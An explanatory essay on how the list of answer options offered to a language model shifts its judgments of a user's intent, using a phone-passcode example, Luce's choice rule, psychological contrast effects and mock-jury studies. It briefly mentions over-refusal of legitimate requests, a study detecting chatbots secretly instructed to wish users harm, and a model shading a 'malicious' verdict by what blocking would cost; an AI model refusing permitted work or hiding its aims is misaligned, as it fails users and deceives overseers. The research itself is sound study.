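# How the answer options offered change language models' judgments of user intent

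## An ambiguous request and the list of answers offered with it

Developers of chatbots and other AI products often want to know what a person means to do with an answer. They commonly show a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to read and write language) the person's message with a short list of possible intentions, and have it pick one. The list may contain only "malicious" and "benign", name particular purposes, or include an option such as "unclear". The model should base its choice on the message, but the choice can also depend on which options the developer listed and what the developer called them. In some cases the list should affect the choice, but researchers have only begun to measure how much it does.

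The question "How do I get into a phone when I don't know the passcode?" fits four explanations: theft or snooping, being locked out, helping a relative, and writing a story. The sender could be a thief, or a jealous partner who wants to read someone's messages. It could also be a person who has forgotten the code to their own phone, a daughter helping her father after a stroke, or a novelist whose detective has found a phone.

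A message like this is an ambiguous request, meaning that someone with harmless aims or someone with harmful aims could plausibly send it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, collected such messages to study how chatbots refuse. One asks what methods are common for preventing network intrusions. An IT specialist strengthening a company's defences might ask that, and so might a hacker hoping to get around them. The researchers paired each message with a harmless motive and a harmful one, and six people judged each pairing. The study kept a message only if at least five of the six agreed with the intended label. Of the 280 messages judged, 45 met this standard, which suggests that people can disagree about intent even when they are given a motive. However, GPT-4o drafted the motives and had instructions not to state the intent outright.

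*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (Saparina and Lapata, 2025) uses "ambiguous" in a different sense, for a question with several distinct readings that lead to different answers. Its example is a request for "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget might apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. In the phone question, only the purpose is in doubt. Its meaning is clear enough, and the same instructions would serve the thief and the daughter equally well.

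An intent judgment is a model's verdict, probability or rating about that purpose. It is narrower than a decision about what to reply. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's model Claude should behave, recommends imagining the same message arriving from 1,000 different users. Its example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Most senders are probably curious or careful, so Claude can probably tell them which chemicals to keep apart. Yet Anthropic wants Claude to refuse some tasks even if only one sender in a million could do harm, and considers other tasks fine even if most senders intend harm. A model can therefore judge a person almost certainly harmless and still be right to refuse.

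### Three ways to ask about the phone

A developer who wants an intent judgment on the phone question could put it to a model in any of these forms:

- Is the person who sent this malicious or benign?
- Is this person planning a theft or writing a story?
- Why is this person asking?

The first two questions are forced choices, meaning the model must pick exactly one answer from a list, called the option set. The answer of interest here is the harmful one, and the alternative to it is called the contrast option. The contrast option is "benign" in the first question and "writing a story" in the second. The third question has no option set.

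"Benign" covers three of the four explanations for the phone question, while "writing a story" covers only one, and probably not a common one. A model that thinks the sender has forgotten their own passcode can express that belief by answering "benign". On the second list, it has to choose between two explanations it considers unlikely. Even a perfect reasoner would give different verdicts on the two lists, and the size of the difference would depend on how common each kind of sender is. The second list also narrows the other option from "malicious" to "theft", which leaves out the jealous partner.

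Some option sets include a middle answer. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o check their messages, they defined three options (benign, malicious and ambiguous) and told it to choose "ambiguous" if the intent remained unclear. By those definitions, the correct label for the phone question on its own is "ambiguous". If a developer offers only "malicious" and "benign", the correct answer is missing and the model must guess.

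*MTMCS-Bench* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer list of specific purposes to test models that take pictures as well as text. In one conversation, a user looks at a photograph of people near a cliff edge and asks what the person in the red jacket is doing, then how close different people are to the edge, then which part of the rock might fail under weight. The model chooses among four descriptions of the user's purpose. One fits this conversation, one fits a harmless version of the conversation that ends with a question about safety equipment, and two are plausible but wrong. The benchmark also includes true-or-false items, each about a single stated purpose.

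Their scores are hard to compare across formats. On conversations of the cliff type, where suspicion builds up gradually, the small open model LLaVA 1.6 got 53% of the four-option questions and 75% of the true-or-false items right. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B did much better on the four-option questions, at 75%, but slightly worse on the true-or-false items, at 72%. Guessing would score 25% on the four-option questions and 50% on the true-or-false items, and the two sets of items also differ in content, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the option set.

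### How researchers read the answer

The chosen label is the simplest record of a forced choice, but also the coarsest. *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how rewording affects models that grade text, notes that when the only answers are yes and no, a shift from a confident yes to a hesitant one counts as perfect consistency. On a five-point scale, the same shift can change the score. Suppose a new contrast option raised a model's probability of "malicious" for the phone question from 0.1 to 0.4. The label would be "benign" both times, and a researcher who recorded only labels would report that adding the option made no difference.

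A typed decision model returns a probability for each option on a supplied list and writes no free text. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, studied a commercial one called Jev. It rounds its probabilities to the nearest hundredth, and a third of those in a pilot run were exactly zero. Identical calls typically return slightly different numbers, so anyone testing the effect of a list must first repeat the same question several times to measure how much the answers vary. Rajput and colleagues conclude that Jev's probabilities are meaningful only relative to the list supplied. A log entry reading "malicious: 0.30" is hard to interpret without knowing the other options.

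Ordinary chat models can yield similar numbers because they assign a probability to every possible next word. In *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, Amram (2026) tried to identify which of two hidden instructions had shaped a chatbot's answer. Amram labelled the instructions A and B, asked a model to choose, and took the difference between the two letters' log probabilities.

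An open question spares the developer from writing a list of answers, but somebody still has to interpret the free-text reply, often by using another list. Liu and colleagues, for instance, also let models simply reply to the conversations, then had GPT-5-mini score each reply from 1 to 5. Switching to free text also changes more than the amount of noise in the measurement. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which examines how test conditions affect safety scores, argues that multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question probably measure different things.

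### Where the question comes up

Companies and researchers put such questions to models in filters that screen messages before a chatbot sees them. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a filter for Southeast Asia, uses the labels safe, sensitive and harmful. Graders in safety tests work similarly. The six models in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) sorted user queries into safe, dual-use and unsafe. The grader in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) sorts replies to requests of ambiguous intent into over-refusal (declining a request that deserved an answer), appropriate and unsafe.

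A chatbot also has to judge what a user means when it decides whether to help, usually without a written list of answers. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for its models, the assistant should assume best intentions when a request is ambiguous. A user who types only "legal insider trading" should get an explanation of how company insiders can lawfully trade shares. Refusing because insider trading is illegal would break this rule.

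### Four changes that look alike

A verdict on the phone question might change for several reasons, and experiments on one of them can easily pass for evidence about another.

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| The request | "a phone" becomes "my phone" |
| The options | "writing a story" replaces "benign", or "unclear" joins the list |
| The names of the options | "malicious" becomes "harmful", with the same definition beside it |
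| The order of the options | "benign or malicious" instead of "malicious or benign" |

A different request gives the model different evidence, so a different verdict is often correct. Anthropic contrasts a user who asks how to whittle a knife with one who asks how to whittle a knife so they can kill their sister. A different verdict is a problem when only the wording has changed. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined pairs of prompts that make the same underlying request in different words, and found that people's ratings of harm shifted with the wording. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains models on ratings broadly like these.) Researchers can also reword the instruction that surrounds the options. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) varies only the phrasing of the task and keeps the options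 "unsafe" and "safe", so any shift comes from the instruction.

Changing the answer options changes the question, while renaming them is supposed not to, but the two are not always easy to tell apart. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models to allocate care between patients, with "decide randomly" as a third option, then relabelled that option "flip a coin", "leave it to chance" and "decline to choose" while holding everything else fixed. Models picked it at a high rate under the first three wordings and less often under "decline to choose", although still in a majority of trials. The first three wordings name the same option, but the fourth seems closer to a new option, since declining to choose is arguably a different act from tossing a coin.

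*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) describes a tendency to answer from an option's name rather than the definition supplied with it. For a model with this tendency, replacing "malicious" with "harmful" could have the same effect as changing the options, even if the developer keeps the definition word for word.

The order of the answer options should not affect a judgment of intent, so careful experiments control for it. Liu and colleagues shuffled their four options. Amram scored every answer with the candidates in both orders and averaged the results. In the main example of an earlier version of Amram's paper, a new detection method appeared to beat ordinary prompted models. Once Amram tested those models with both orders, they did about as well as the new method, so Amram chose a different main example.

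### The missing experiment

A researcher could easily test this directly by taking a few hundred ambiguous requests, keeping the option "malicious" and its definition fixed, and changing only the contrast option, from "benign" to "curious" to "writing a story". The researcher would present each list in both orders and record the probability of "malicious" each time. No one appears to have published this experiment. In October 2026, Rajput and colleagues wrote that they knew of no direct measurement of even the more general question of whether a dedicated decision model keeps the odds between two options fixed when the rest of the list changes.

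Their own study comes closest in design. They added one option at a time to a list and measured how the relative odds of two other options changed. The texts were customer messages to a bank, general requests to an assistant, and news items. The options were topics or tasks, such as those a banking customer might raise. None of the judgments concerned harm.

Amram's study is closer in subject. GPT-4.1 had to distinguish the answers of a chatbot secretly instructed to wish the user harm while behaving well from those of a model with no hidden instruction and, in a separate task, from those of a model with a secret wish to become the user's friend. With 30 answers pooled, it scored 0.48 on the first task and 0.64 on the second, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both the comparison answers and the contrast option differed between the tasks, so either could explain the gap. GPT-4.1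 was also judging a chatbot's answers rather than a user's request.

The rest of the evidence is also indirect. It includes psychological experiments on how people judge one thing when they see it beside another, studies of models' answers about motives when no options are offered, and tests that rename options or add an answer such as "unclear". These studies either change something similar to the contrast option or change the contrast option itself in a task that has little to do with a user's motives.

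Accuracy is a poor measure here because ambiguous requests often have no agreed right answer. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) compared new human labels with the original ones in WildGuardMix, a collection of prompts for training safety filters. The labels matched on 72.5% of prompts, changed from safe to harmful on 15.2%, and changed from harmful to safe on 12.3%. Some of that disagreement may come from the answer options, since the new annotators could mark a prompt as uncertainly safe or uncertainly harmful, and the researchers later merged those answers into two categories. For the phone question, it is more useful to measure how much the verdict changes when only the list of answers changes.

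## When different options should change the answer

Suppose 100 people ask how to get into a phone without the passcode. Of these, 60 have locked themselves out of their own phone, 25 are helping a relative, 10 want to steal from or snoop on someone, and 5 are writing a story. With these invented figures, we can work out what a perfect reasoner would answer to each version of the question.

The reasoner knows these shares and sees only the message. A developer offers two explanations, asks the reasoner to assume that one of them is right, and asks how likely theft is (which here includes snooping). The reasoner excludes every sender who fits neither explanation. If the alternative to theft is "own phone", 70 senders remain and 10 of them are thieves, so the probability of theft is 14%. If the alternative is "writing a story", 15 remain and 10 of them are thieves, so the probability is 67%.

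| Contrast option | Senders who remain | Probability of theft | Odds of theft against the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own phone | 70 | 14% | 1 to 6 |
| Helping a relative | 35 | 29% | 2 to 5 |
| Writing a story | 15 | 67% | 2 to 1 |
| Anything else | 100 | 10% | 1 to 9 |

A filter that blocks every message scoring above 50% would let this message through with three of the lists and block it with the fourth. (The 50% is only for illustration, since a sensible cut-off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.) The reasoner is unbiased, and its estimate of the chance that the sender is a thief stays at 10% throughout. The 67% is the correct answer to a rather odd question, and a developer who read it as the chance that the sender is a thief would be wrong by a factor of nearly seven.

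### Luce's choice rule

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce published a general form of this arithmetic in 1959. Each option i has a strength v_i, which is a positive number, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of everything on the list:

P(i) = v_i / (sum of v_j over all options j on the list)

For the phone question, the strengths are 10, 60, 25 and 5. To compare two options, i and k, divide one probability by the other. Both have the same total underneath, so it cancels:

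P(i) / P(k) = v_i / v_k

The other options enter the formula only through that total, so the odds between i and k are the same on every list that contains them both. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Luce instead began by requiring constant odds and derived the formula from that, as Rodríguez explains in *The Conditional Logit Model*, a set of teaching notes.

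Luce wrote about choices, such as which product a shopper picks, but his rule fits beliefs at least as well. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* that it has the same form as the ordinary rule for conditional probability. The chance of picking an option from a long list equals the chance that the pick falls within a shorter list that includes the option, times the chance of picking the option from that shorter list. In the phone example, theft and story together account for 15% of senders, and theft accounts for two thirds of that 15%, which gives the original 10%. A reasoner who only rescales probabilities to fit the list will therefore always obey IIA.

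We can therefore test a model by changing the list of options. Each option's share may change, but the odds between any two options that stay on the list should not. For example, a perfect reasoner offered "theft" and "own phone" answers 14% and 86%. After the developer adds "helping a relative", the reasoner gives 11% to theft, 63% to own phone and 26% to helping a relative. The odds of theft against own phone are 1 to 6 in both cases.

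Another model might start from the same 14% and 86% but answer 20%, 60% and 20% on the longer list. Its odds would go from about 1:6 to 1:3. Researchers usually report such a change as a shift in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in nats. Doubling or halving the odds shifts the log-odds by 0.69 nats, which is how far this model has moved. Unlike the perfect reasoner, whose top answer changed without any error, this model has made an error even though its top answer is "own phone" both times.

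The test needs two options that appear on both lists, so it can't be used on the most natural experiment. If a researcher replaces "own phone" with "writing a story", only "theft" appears on both lists, and there are no odds to compare. Adding a third question that offers own phone and story solves this, because the odds can be multiplied. If theft against own phone is 1 to 6, and own phone against story is 12 to 1, then theft against story has to be 2 to 1. *Debreu's choice model* (Blavatskyy, 2024) gives the general form, which choice theorists call the product rule. A model could answer 14% for theft against own phone and 67% for theft against story, as the perfect reasoner would, and still break the rule if it put own phone against story at only 3 to 1.

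### Splitting "benign" into three

A developer might replace the single option "benign" with three harmless purposes: own phone, relative and story. If their strengths are 60, 25 and 5, they add up to the 90 that "benign" had, and "malicious" stays at 10%. However, Luce's rule doesn't require the three strengths to add up to 90. A model might score each option by how harmless it sounds and give all three a strength of 90. "Malicious" would then fall to 10 out of 280, or under 4%. The developer could lower it further by adding more harmless purposes.

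The problem is plainer when two options are exact duplicates. The economist Gerard Debreu raised it in a 1960 review of Luce's book. His example, as Blavatskyy recounts, was a choice between a Debussy quartet and Beethoven's Eighth Symphony, to which he added a second recording of the Beethoven under another conductor. Economists now use buses instead. In Rodríguez's version, half of all travellers take the train, a quarter take a red bus and a quarter take a blue bus, and the bus passengers do not care about colour. If the blue buses stop running, their passengers should board the red ones, so that train and bus each carry half the travellers. Under Luce's rule, the odds of train against red bus must stay at 2 to 1, so a third of all bus passengers would have to switch to the train.

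Suppose a perfect reasoner gives "malicious" 10% and "benign" 90% on a short list of intentions, and then "harmless" and "innocent" are added. The reasoner keeps "malicious" at 10% and splits the other 90% among three names for the same thing, perhaps 30% each. The odds of "malicious" against "benign" change from 1 to 9 to 1 to 3, a shift of 1.1 nats, which is a large error under the IIA test. A model that keeps the odds at 1 to 9 against each of the three names passes the test but gives "malicious" less than 4%.

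This is a hard case because the correct answer fails and an incorrect one passes. The rule for conditional probability applies to explanations that exclude one another. "Benign" and "harmless" are the same explanation, so the 30% for "benign" reflects a preference between words as well as a belief about the sender. The odds of "malicious" against all three names together should stay the same. Elimination by aspects, a rival theory of human choice, has duplicates dividing a share between them, and people do often depart from Luce's rule. Rajput and colleagues therefore measured the odds both against an option's original wording and against that wording and an added paraphrase together. Luce's rule predicted that adding the paraphrase would leave the first unchanged and shift the second by 0.69 nats, while elimination by aspects predicted the reverse.

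Real lists of options seldom contain exact duplicates, but "curious" and "doing research" are close. How far they should split one probability between them depends on how many senders fit both, which nobody knows. Rodríguez, writing about independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in general, says that whether it is reasonable depends very much on the choices. A researcher applying it to intentions should remove near-duplicates first.

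### From a changed verdict to a charge of bias

Someone who sees a verdict flip when the options change may reason like this:

1. A model called the sender a thief on one list and gave a harmless purpose on another.
2. The message, the instructions and the model were the same both times.
3. A judgment of why somebody sent a message should depend only on the message.
4. Therefore the model is biased.

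An experimenter can establish the first two premises by repeating each question and shuffling the options. The argument depends mostly on the third premise, to which there are three replies.

One reply is that changing the options only rescaled the probabilities. The perfect reasoner satisfies premises 1 and 2 and is not biased, so the conclusion does not follow. Premise 3 is true of the reasoner's belief, which stayed at 10%, but not of its answer, which had to fit the list. But rescaling justifies a change only if the change is the right size. If a model gives theft 95% against "writing a story", a researcher can check whether rescaling accounts for that by putting all four explanations on one list or by using the chain of odds described above.

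A stronger reply is that the odds themselves should sometimes change. People who write questions usually have reasons for the options they include, and a developer who offers "malicious" has probably seen malicious requests or expects them. Suppose a developer starts with "theft" and "own phone" and then adds "bought a locked phone second-hand", presumably because phones of doubtful origin turn up on the service. If thieves' messages come with that third option twice as often as messages from people locked out of their own phones, a good reasoner should double the odds of "theft" against "own phone" from 1:6 to 1:3, even though this violates IIA by 0.69 nats.

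Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, work out when simple rescaling is right. Being told that the truth lies in some set can convey more than that fact alone, because the speaker had to choose which set to mention. Rescaling gives the right answer if the chance of hearing about that set is the same whichever of its members is true, a condition statisticians call "coarsening at random". The condition fails in the puzzle of the three prisoners. Two of the three will be executed, so each has a two-thirds chance of dying. One prisoner asks the jailer to name another who will die, then rescales and puts his own chance at one half. He would have reached the same figure whichever name he heard, so his estimate fell even though he learned nothing about his own fate.

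The phone question becomes the same puzzle if the questioner knows the truth and always offers "theft" with one harmless explanation, making sure that the right answer is on the list. Rescaling then gives theft 14%, 29% or 67%, depending on the list. All three are above the original 10%, so every possible list would make the sender look worse, even though this questioner mentions theft every time. Rescaling fails here because it counts all ten thieves on each list. If the questioner picks the harmless option at random whenever the sender is a thief, about 3.3 of the ten thieves belong to each list, and the correct figures are 5%, 12% and 40%. Weighted by how often each list comes up, they average 10%. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) traces the difficulty to possible sets that overlap, and these three lists overlap because they all contain "theft".

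This may apply less to real filters, because most developers presumably write one list of options before any message arrives and use it for every message. Such a list contains no information about a particular sender, though it may reflect the kind of people who use the service. An experimenter can remove that information too by telling the model that a computer drew the options at random and by using the same lists for every message. A model that accepted this explanation would have no reason to change the odds it gives one intent over another in response to the options.

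The final reason the answer might reasonably change is that the options overlap. A teenager who wonders whether she could get into her sister's phone and read the messages is curious and also means harm. Suppose that of 100 people who send a message, 40 are curious, 10 mean harm, and 6 of those 10 are both. If the options are "malicious or curious", 44 senders fit at least one. If the reasoner counts the mixed cases as "curious", the probability of "malicious" is 4 out of 44, or 9%. If it counts them as "malicious", the probability is 10 out of 44, or 23%. Neither answer is a mistake, because the developer never explained how to classify someone who is both. The developer could fix this by defining the second option as "curious, with no wish to use the answer against anyone", or by asking about each property separately.

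Luce thought of his axiom as a standard of rationality. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without considering something beyond them, such as the chooser's objectives or values. Sen seems to be right about intent judgments, since a shift of 0.69 nats can be a mistake or good reasoning depending on what the options mean and how they were selected. A researcher who controls both can repair premise 3. If the options are mutually exclusive and the list carries no information about the sender, the odds between two options should depend only on the message.

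### What would count as an error

Under those conditions, any of these results would show a real mistake:

1. The odds between two options move when a third joins the list, by more than they move when the researcher repeats the same question.
2. The model gives probabilities for "malicious" and "not malicious", in answer to separate questions, that do not add up to one.
3. The verdict follows an option's name when the name and the definition disagree.

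For the first check, Rajput and colleagues added 0.005 to every probability before taking the ratio, because the decision model Jev returns exact zeros, which would make the odds infinite or undefined. Software can also change the odds when the underlying scores stay the same. In one model that *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) examined, the program divides the scores by 1.91 when there are two options and by 0.5 when there are more than ten. The same gap between two options therefore becomes almost four times as large on the long list, and the researchers had to undo the division before comparing lists. Both studies found that the odds changed, on tasks unrelated to harm.

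A forced choice always passes the second check, because the probabilities on a list add up to one by construction. The researcher has to ask "Is this malicious?" and "Is this not malicious?" as separate questions. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) used this method on 160 items, a mix of sentence pairs and medical research questions. Each item had three possible labels, and every question stated that exactly one applied. The sum of Jev's probabilities for "the label is X" and "the label is not X" differed from one by 0.064 on average, about five times what its random variation would produce. For Qwen3.8-27B, an open language model, the average difference was 0.293 when the researchers read the probability from the first word of its answer, and 0.122 when they asked it to write the probability out.

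Judged by the first word of its answers, Qwen leaned towards "no" for both a statement and its opposite in 196 of 480 pairs. A filter that worked this way could answer "no" both when asked whether a message is malicious and when asked whether it is not, so its handling of the message would depend on which question the developer chose. The probabilities Qwen wrote in its answers leaned towards accepting both statements, so part of the error comes from how researchers extract the number. The error also varies between models. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 passed this check almost perfectly.

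Jev did worse with three labels than with a statement and its opposite. When the researchers asked about each label separately, its probabilities added up to 1.14 on average, rather than 1. A developer who asked four separate yes-or-no questions about the phone message could not safely treat the answers as shares of the senders.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) applies a related rule, the law of total probability. If a model gives one probability of theft for senders who own the phone and another for those who do not, its overall probability should be the average of the two, weighted by how common each kind of sender is. Seven leading models differed about 4.5-fold in how closely they followed this law, and persistent violations suggested that a model was also wrong about the facts. Consistency does not show that a model is right, however, because one that answered 50% to "malicious" and 50% to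 "not malicious" for every message would be useless but would never fail the second check.

The third check can use the design of *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026), which kept the question, the names and the definitions fixed and swapped only which name went with which definition. In the phone example, "malicious" would now mean "has forgotten the code to their own phone", and "benign" would mean "wants to get into someone else's phone". If a message makes clear that the phone is the sender's own, a model that follows the definitions should answer "malicious". A model that still answers "benign" has, by the developer's definitions, said that the sender wants to get into someone else's phone. The study found that names can override definitions in this way in more than one family of models.

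A swapped list looks like a typing error, and a sensible person might correct it. A less drastic test keeps the definitions but replaces the names with "Option 1" and "Option 2". If the probability the model assigns to the harmful definition then changes, the word "malicious" was affecting its judgment separately from the definition.

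## Contrast effects in human judgment

Psychologists call two different findings "contrast effects." In the first, a person's judgment of something moves away from whatever they compare it with, so a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. In the second, a person's choice between two options changes when a third is added, so a settlement offer looks better beside a slightly worse one. Only the second depends on the list of answers, but a researcher who runs a careless experiment on intent judgments could produce either effect and mistake it for the other.

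### Judging a thing against a standard

Sherif, Taub and Hovland (1958) had people lift weights and sort them into six categories, from lightest to heaviest. They then added another weight, called an anchor, for people to compare the others with. If the anchor was about as heavy as the heaviest weight in the set, people judged the other weights to be heavier than before, a shift towards the anchor that psychologists call assimilation. If the anchor was much heavier than the rest, people judged the other weights to be lighter than before, which is called contrast.

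Even a standard far from the thing being judged can pull judgments towards it instead of pushing them away. *Salience Theory of Judicial Decisions* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) describes an experiment by Guthrie and colleagues with American federal magistrate judges. The judges read about an electrician who had lost the use of his legs after a delivery truck with faulty brakes hit him. Some of them first had to rule on a motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, which was plainly untrue. Those judges awarded an average of $882,000, compared with $1.25 million from judges who never saw the motion.

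Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory (1965) predicts ratings from the whole set of things a person has seen. It says that people compromise between two ways of placing an item. The range value R is how far the item lies between the lowest and highest items in the set, from 0 to 1. The frequency value F is the share of the other items that rank below it. The judgment J is a weighted average of the two:

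J = wR + (1 − w)F

The weight w is often close to one half. Suppose a moderator reads five messages whose underlying suspiciousness scores are 10, 15, 20, 40 and 90, and the phone question scores 40. Its range value is 30/80, or 0.38, and its frequency value is 3/4, because three of the other four messages rank below it. With equal weights, J is 0.56. If the other messages scored 30, 70, 80 and 90 instead, the range value would be 0.17 and the frequency value 0.25, so J would be 0.21. On a five-point scale of suspicion, the moderator would rate the same question just over 3 in the first batch and just under 2 in the second.

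The moderator may not have changed their mind about the sender, since people also adjust how they use a rating scale to suit what they are rating. Either way, the shift comes from the other messages and would appear even if the answer options stayed the same, so an experimenter studying answer options should show each message on its own or shuffle the order. Legal psychologists study a version of this effect in which people judge cases instead of messages. Palo Alto University's *It's all relative*, a summary of a 2019 paper by Butterfield and Bitter, warns prosecutors and jurors that a contrasting case can affect how they judge the one before them.

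### Choosing from a list

Under Luce's choice rule, an option added to a list takes choices from all the others in proportion to how often each was chosen before. When people choose, though, it often takes more from the options it resembles. This is the similarity effect, and Amos Tversky's theory of elimination by aspects (1972) explains it. In that theory, each option has a set of features, or aspects, each with a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with heavier ones more likely to be picked, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats this until one option is left.

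The phone question can illustrate this with invented weights. "Theft" has the aspect "means harm", with a weight of 4. "Own phone" and "helping a relative" share the aspect "has permission", with a weight of 3, and each also has one aspect of its own with a weight of 1. When the list is "theft" and "own phone", the weights are 4 against 4, so each option gets 50%. Adding "helping a relative" brings the total weight to 9. "Theft" wins if "means harm" is selected, which happens 44% of the time, and the two harmless options get 28% each. The odds of "theft" against "own phone" therefore rise from 1:1 to 1.6:1, a shift of 0.47 nats. Under Luce's rule, each of the three options would have had a third.

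Elimination by aspects still satisfies a weaker rule called regularity, under which adding an option can never raise the probability of choosing one that was already there. The attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982, violates regularity. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) describes the standard design. Two options are each better than the other on one feature. The researcher then adds a decoy that is worse than one of them, the target, in every respect but worse than the other in only some. Adding the decoy makes people more likely to choose the target.

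Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996), in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, found this effect in legal decisions and called it "contrast", which is why the two bodies of research share the term. In one of their five experiments, which Bordalo and colleagues recount, Stanford undergraduates advised a professor who believed that her university had denied her tenure because she was a woman. One settlement offered an affirmative action plan for her department, with no money and no admission of wrongdoing. The other offered a public admission and $45,000. Half the students who saw only these two offers recommended the $45,000 settlement. Another group also saw a third settlement, which offered a public admission and a $35,000 donation to a charity of her choice. This was clearly worse than the $45,000 offer, which would let her donate $35,000 herself and keep $10,000. Of the students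 who saw all three, 76% recommended the $45,000 offer.

Bordalo and colleagues explain the effect with a theory in which people give extra weight to whatever stands out from the average of the list. In one example, a shopper values a $20 French wine at $30 and a $10 Australian wine at $20. The French wine is 20% above the average quality but 33% above the average price, so its price stands out more and the shopper buys the Australian wine. If the shop adds a third wine, as good as the French one but costing $30, the average price rises to $20. The French wine now has an average price and above-average quality, so the shopper buys it instead. In this theory people compare each option with the average of the list, so the two kinds of contrast effect would be more closely related than their separate literatures suggest.

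Kelman and colleagues also found a compromise effect, in which people favour an option more when it is in the middle of the range than when it is at one end. Itamar Simonson had shown this with consumer products in 1989. Kelman and colleagues' 2012 book chapter based on the same research, also titled *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, gives an example with cameras. When people could choose a low-end or a midlevel Minolta, half chose each. When the catalogue also offered a high-end model, more than half chose the midlevel one. Simonson and Tversky (1992) attributed such results to "extremeness aversion", a dislike of options at either end of the range.

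Researchers disagree about how often the attraction effect occurs outside stylised experiments. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) found it when they described products with numbers, but it mostly disappeared when people saw pictures or tried the products. Yang and Lynn (2014) failed to find it in most of their attempts. Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect needs certain conditions, such as people noticing that the decoy is worse than the target. Valkanova and Yordanov agree with the reply and call the effect consistently reproducible when researchers keep the main features of the original design. They also cite reports of it in primates, frogs and amoeboid organisms.

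Both sides may be right, because the critics changed the features that the defenders consider essential. The critics' results seem more relevant to judgments of intent, because "malicious" and "benign" are words without numerical features, and it is hard to say what would make one motive worse than another in every respect.

### Mock jurors and their verdicts

Jurors' task is much closer to a safety filter's, because they read about a person's conduct and choose a description of it from a list that someone else wrote. The list of verdicts became controversial after the trial of Ronald August, a white policeman who shot a black teenager, Auburey Pollard, at the Algiers Motel during the 1967 Detroit riots. The judge allowed the jury only two verdicts, innocent or guilty of first-degree murder. The jury acquitted August, and many lawyers blamed the acquittal on the lack of verdicts in between.

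In a study published in 1972, Neil Vidmar tested this idea by giving mock jurors a similar shooting case with different sets of verdicts. *Latitude and Severity of Sentencing Options, Race of the Victim* (Kaplan and Simon, 1972) reports his main figures. When jurors could choose only between the two extreme verdicts, 54% chose innocent and 46% chose first-degree murder. When they could also choose manslaughter or second-degree murder, 8% chose each extreme.

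Acquittals fell by 46 percentage points in Vidmar's study when jurors had more verdicts to choose from, without any sign that their reasoning was inconsistent. Jurors who wanted a middle verdict took one when they could. The change hardly violates IIA, because the odds of innocent against first-degree murder were 54 to 46 on the short list and 8 to 8 on the long one, a shift of only 0.16 nats. However, so few jurors chose either extreme on the long list that the second ratio is imprecise, so the figures cannot show that the odds stayed fixed.

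Kaplan and Simon ran their own experiment with 307 white undergraduates at Wayne State University. Each read about a driver who had killed a pedestrian and chose a verdict from one of four lists. The researchers gave the prison sentence for each guilty verdict but did not define the verdicts. They also varied the victim's race, which made little difference, and the strength of the evidence. The ranges below run between the results for black and white victims.

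| Guilty verdicts offered | Sentence | Jurors choosing "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree murder | 25 years to life | 76% |
| Second-degree murder | 5 to 20 years | 56–61% |
| Manslaughter | 1 to 5 years | 45–55% |
| All three | As above | 42–45% |

In this experiment, the odds between two verdicts sometimes changed with the other verdicts available. When first-degree murder was the only guilty verdict, about one juror chose it for every three who chose innocent. When all three guilty verdicts were available, only one of 71 jurors chose it, while 31 chose innocent. Adding the milder verdicts reduced first-degree murder's share by a much larger proportion than innocent's, as the similarity effect predicts. The odds of manslaughter against innocent hardly changed.

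The effect of the verdict list also depended on the strength of the evidence. When the evidence was weak, 94% of jurors acquitted the driver and the list made no significant difference. When it was strong, with a drunk driver running a red light, 9 of 21 jurors acquitted him if the only alternative was first-degree murder, but none of the 18 who could choose manslaughter acquitted him. The groups are small, but the results suggest that a badly chosen contrast option can distort verdicts even when the facts are fairly clear.

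According to Brest (2006), in *Amos Tversky's contributions to legal scholarship*, Kelman and colleagues ran a study in the 1990s that offered some people two grades of homicide and others three, as different American jurisdictions do. People's choices depended strongly on which grades were offered. A compromise effect would make one grade more popular when a more serious grade was added, because the first would no longer be the harshest option.

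All of these studies have the same weakness as evidence about intent. A verdict both judges the defendant and determines the punishment, so jurors who agree about the facts can reasonably choose differently when the penalties differ. Lundberg (2017) shows this with an economic model in *The Economics of Judge and Jury Decision Making*. A lighter sentence makes a wrongful conviction less harmful, so a rational juror should require less proof to convict. Suppose convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as freeing a guilty one. The juror should then convict only when at least 90% sure. If a lighter sentence makes it only four times as bad, 80% is enough. A juror who is 85% sure would therefore acquit under the harsher sentence and convict under the lighter one, without changing their mind about what the driver did.

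Lundberg also found that judges in federal trials without a jury were less likely to convict on more serious charges. This fits the model, although the evidence may also have differed between serious and minor cases. A developer who asks a language model "malicious or benign?" faces a similar problem if the language model has information that a "malicious" answer will get the user blocked. The answer may then partly reflect the language model's estimate of how much harm a wrongful block would do.

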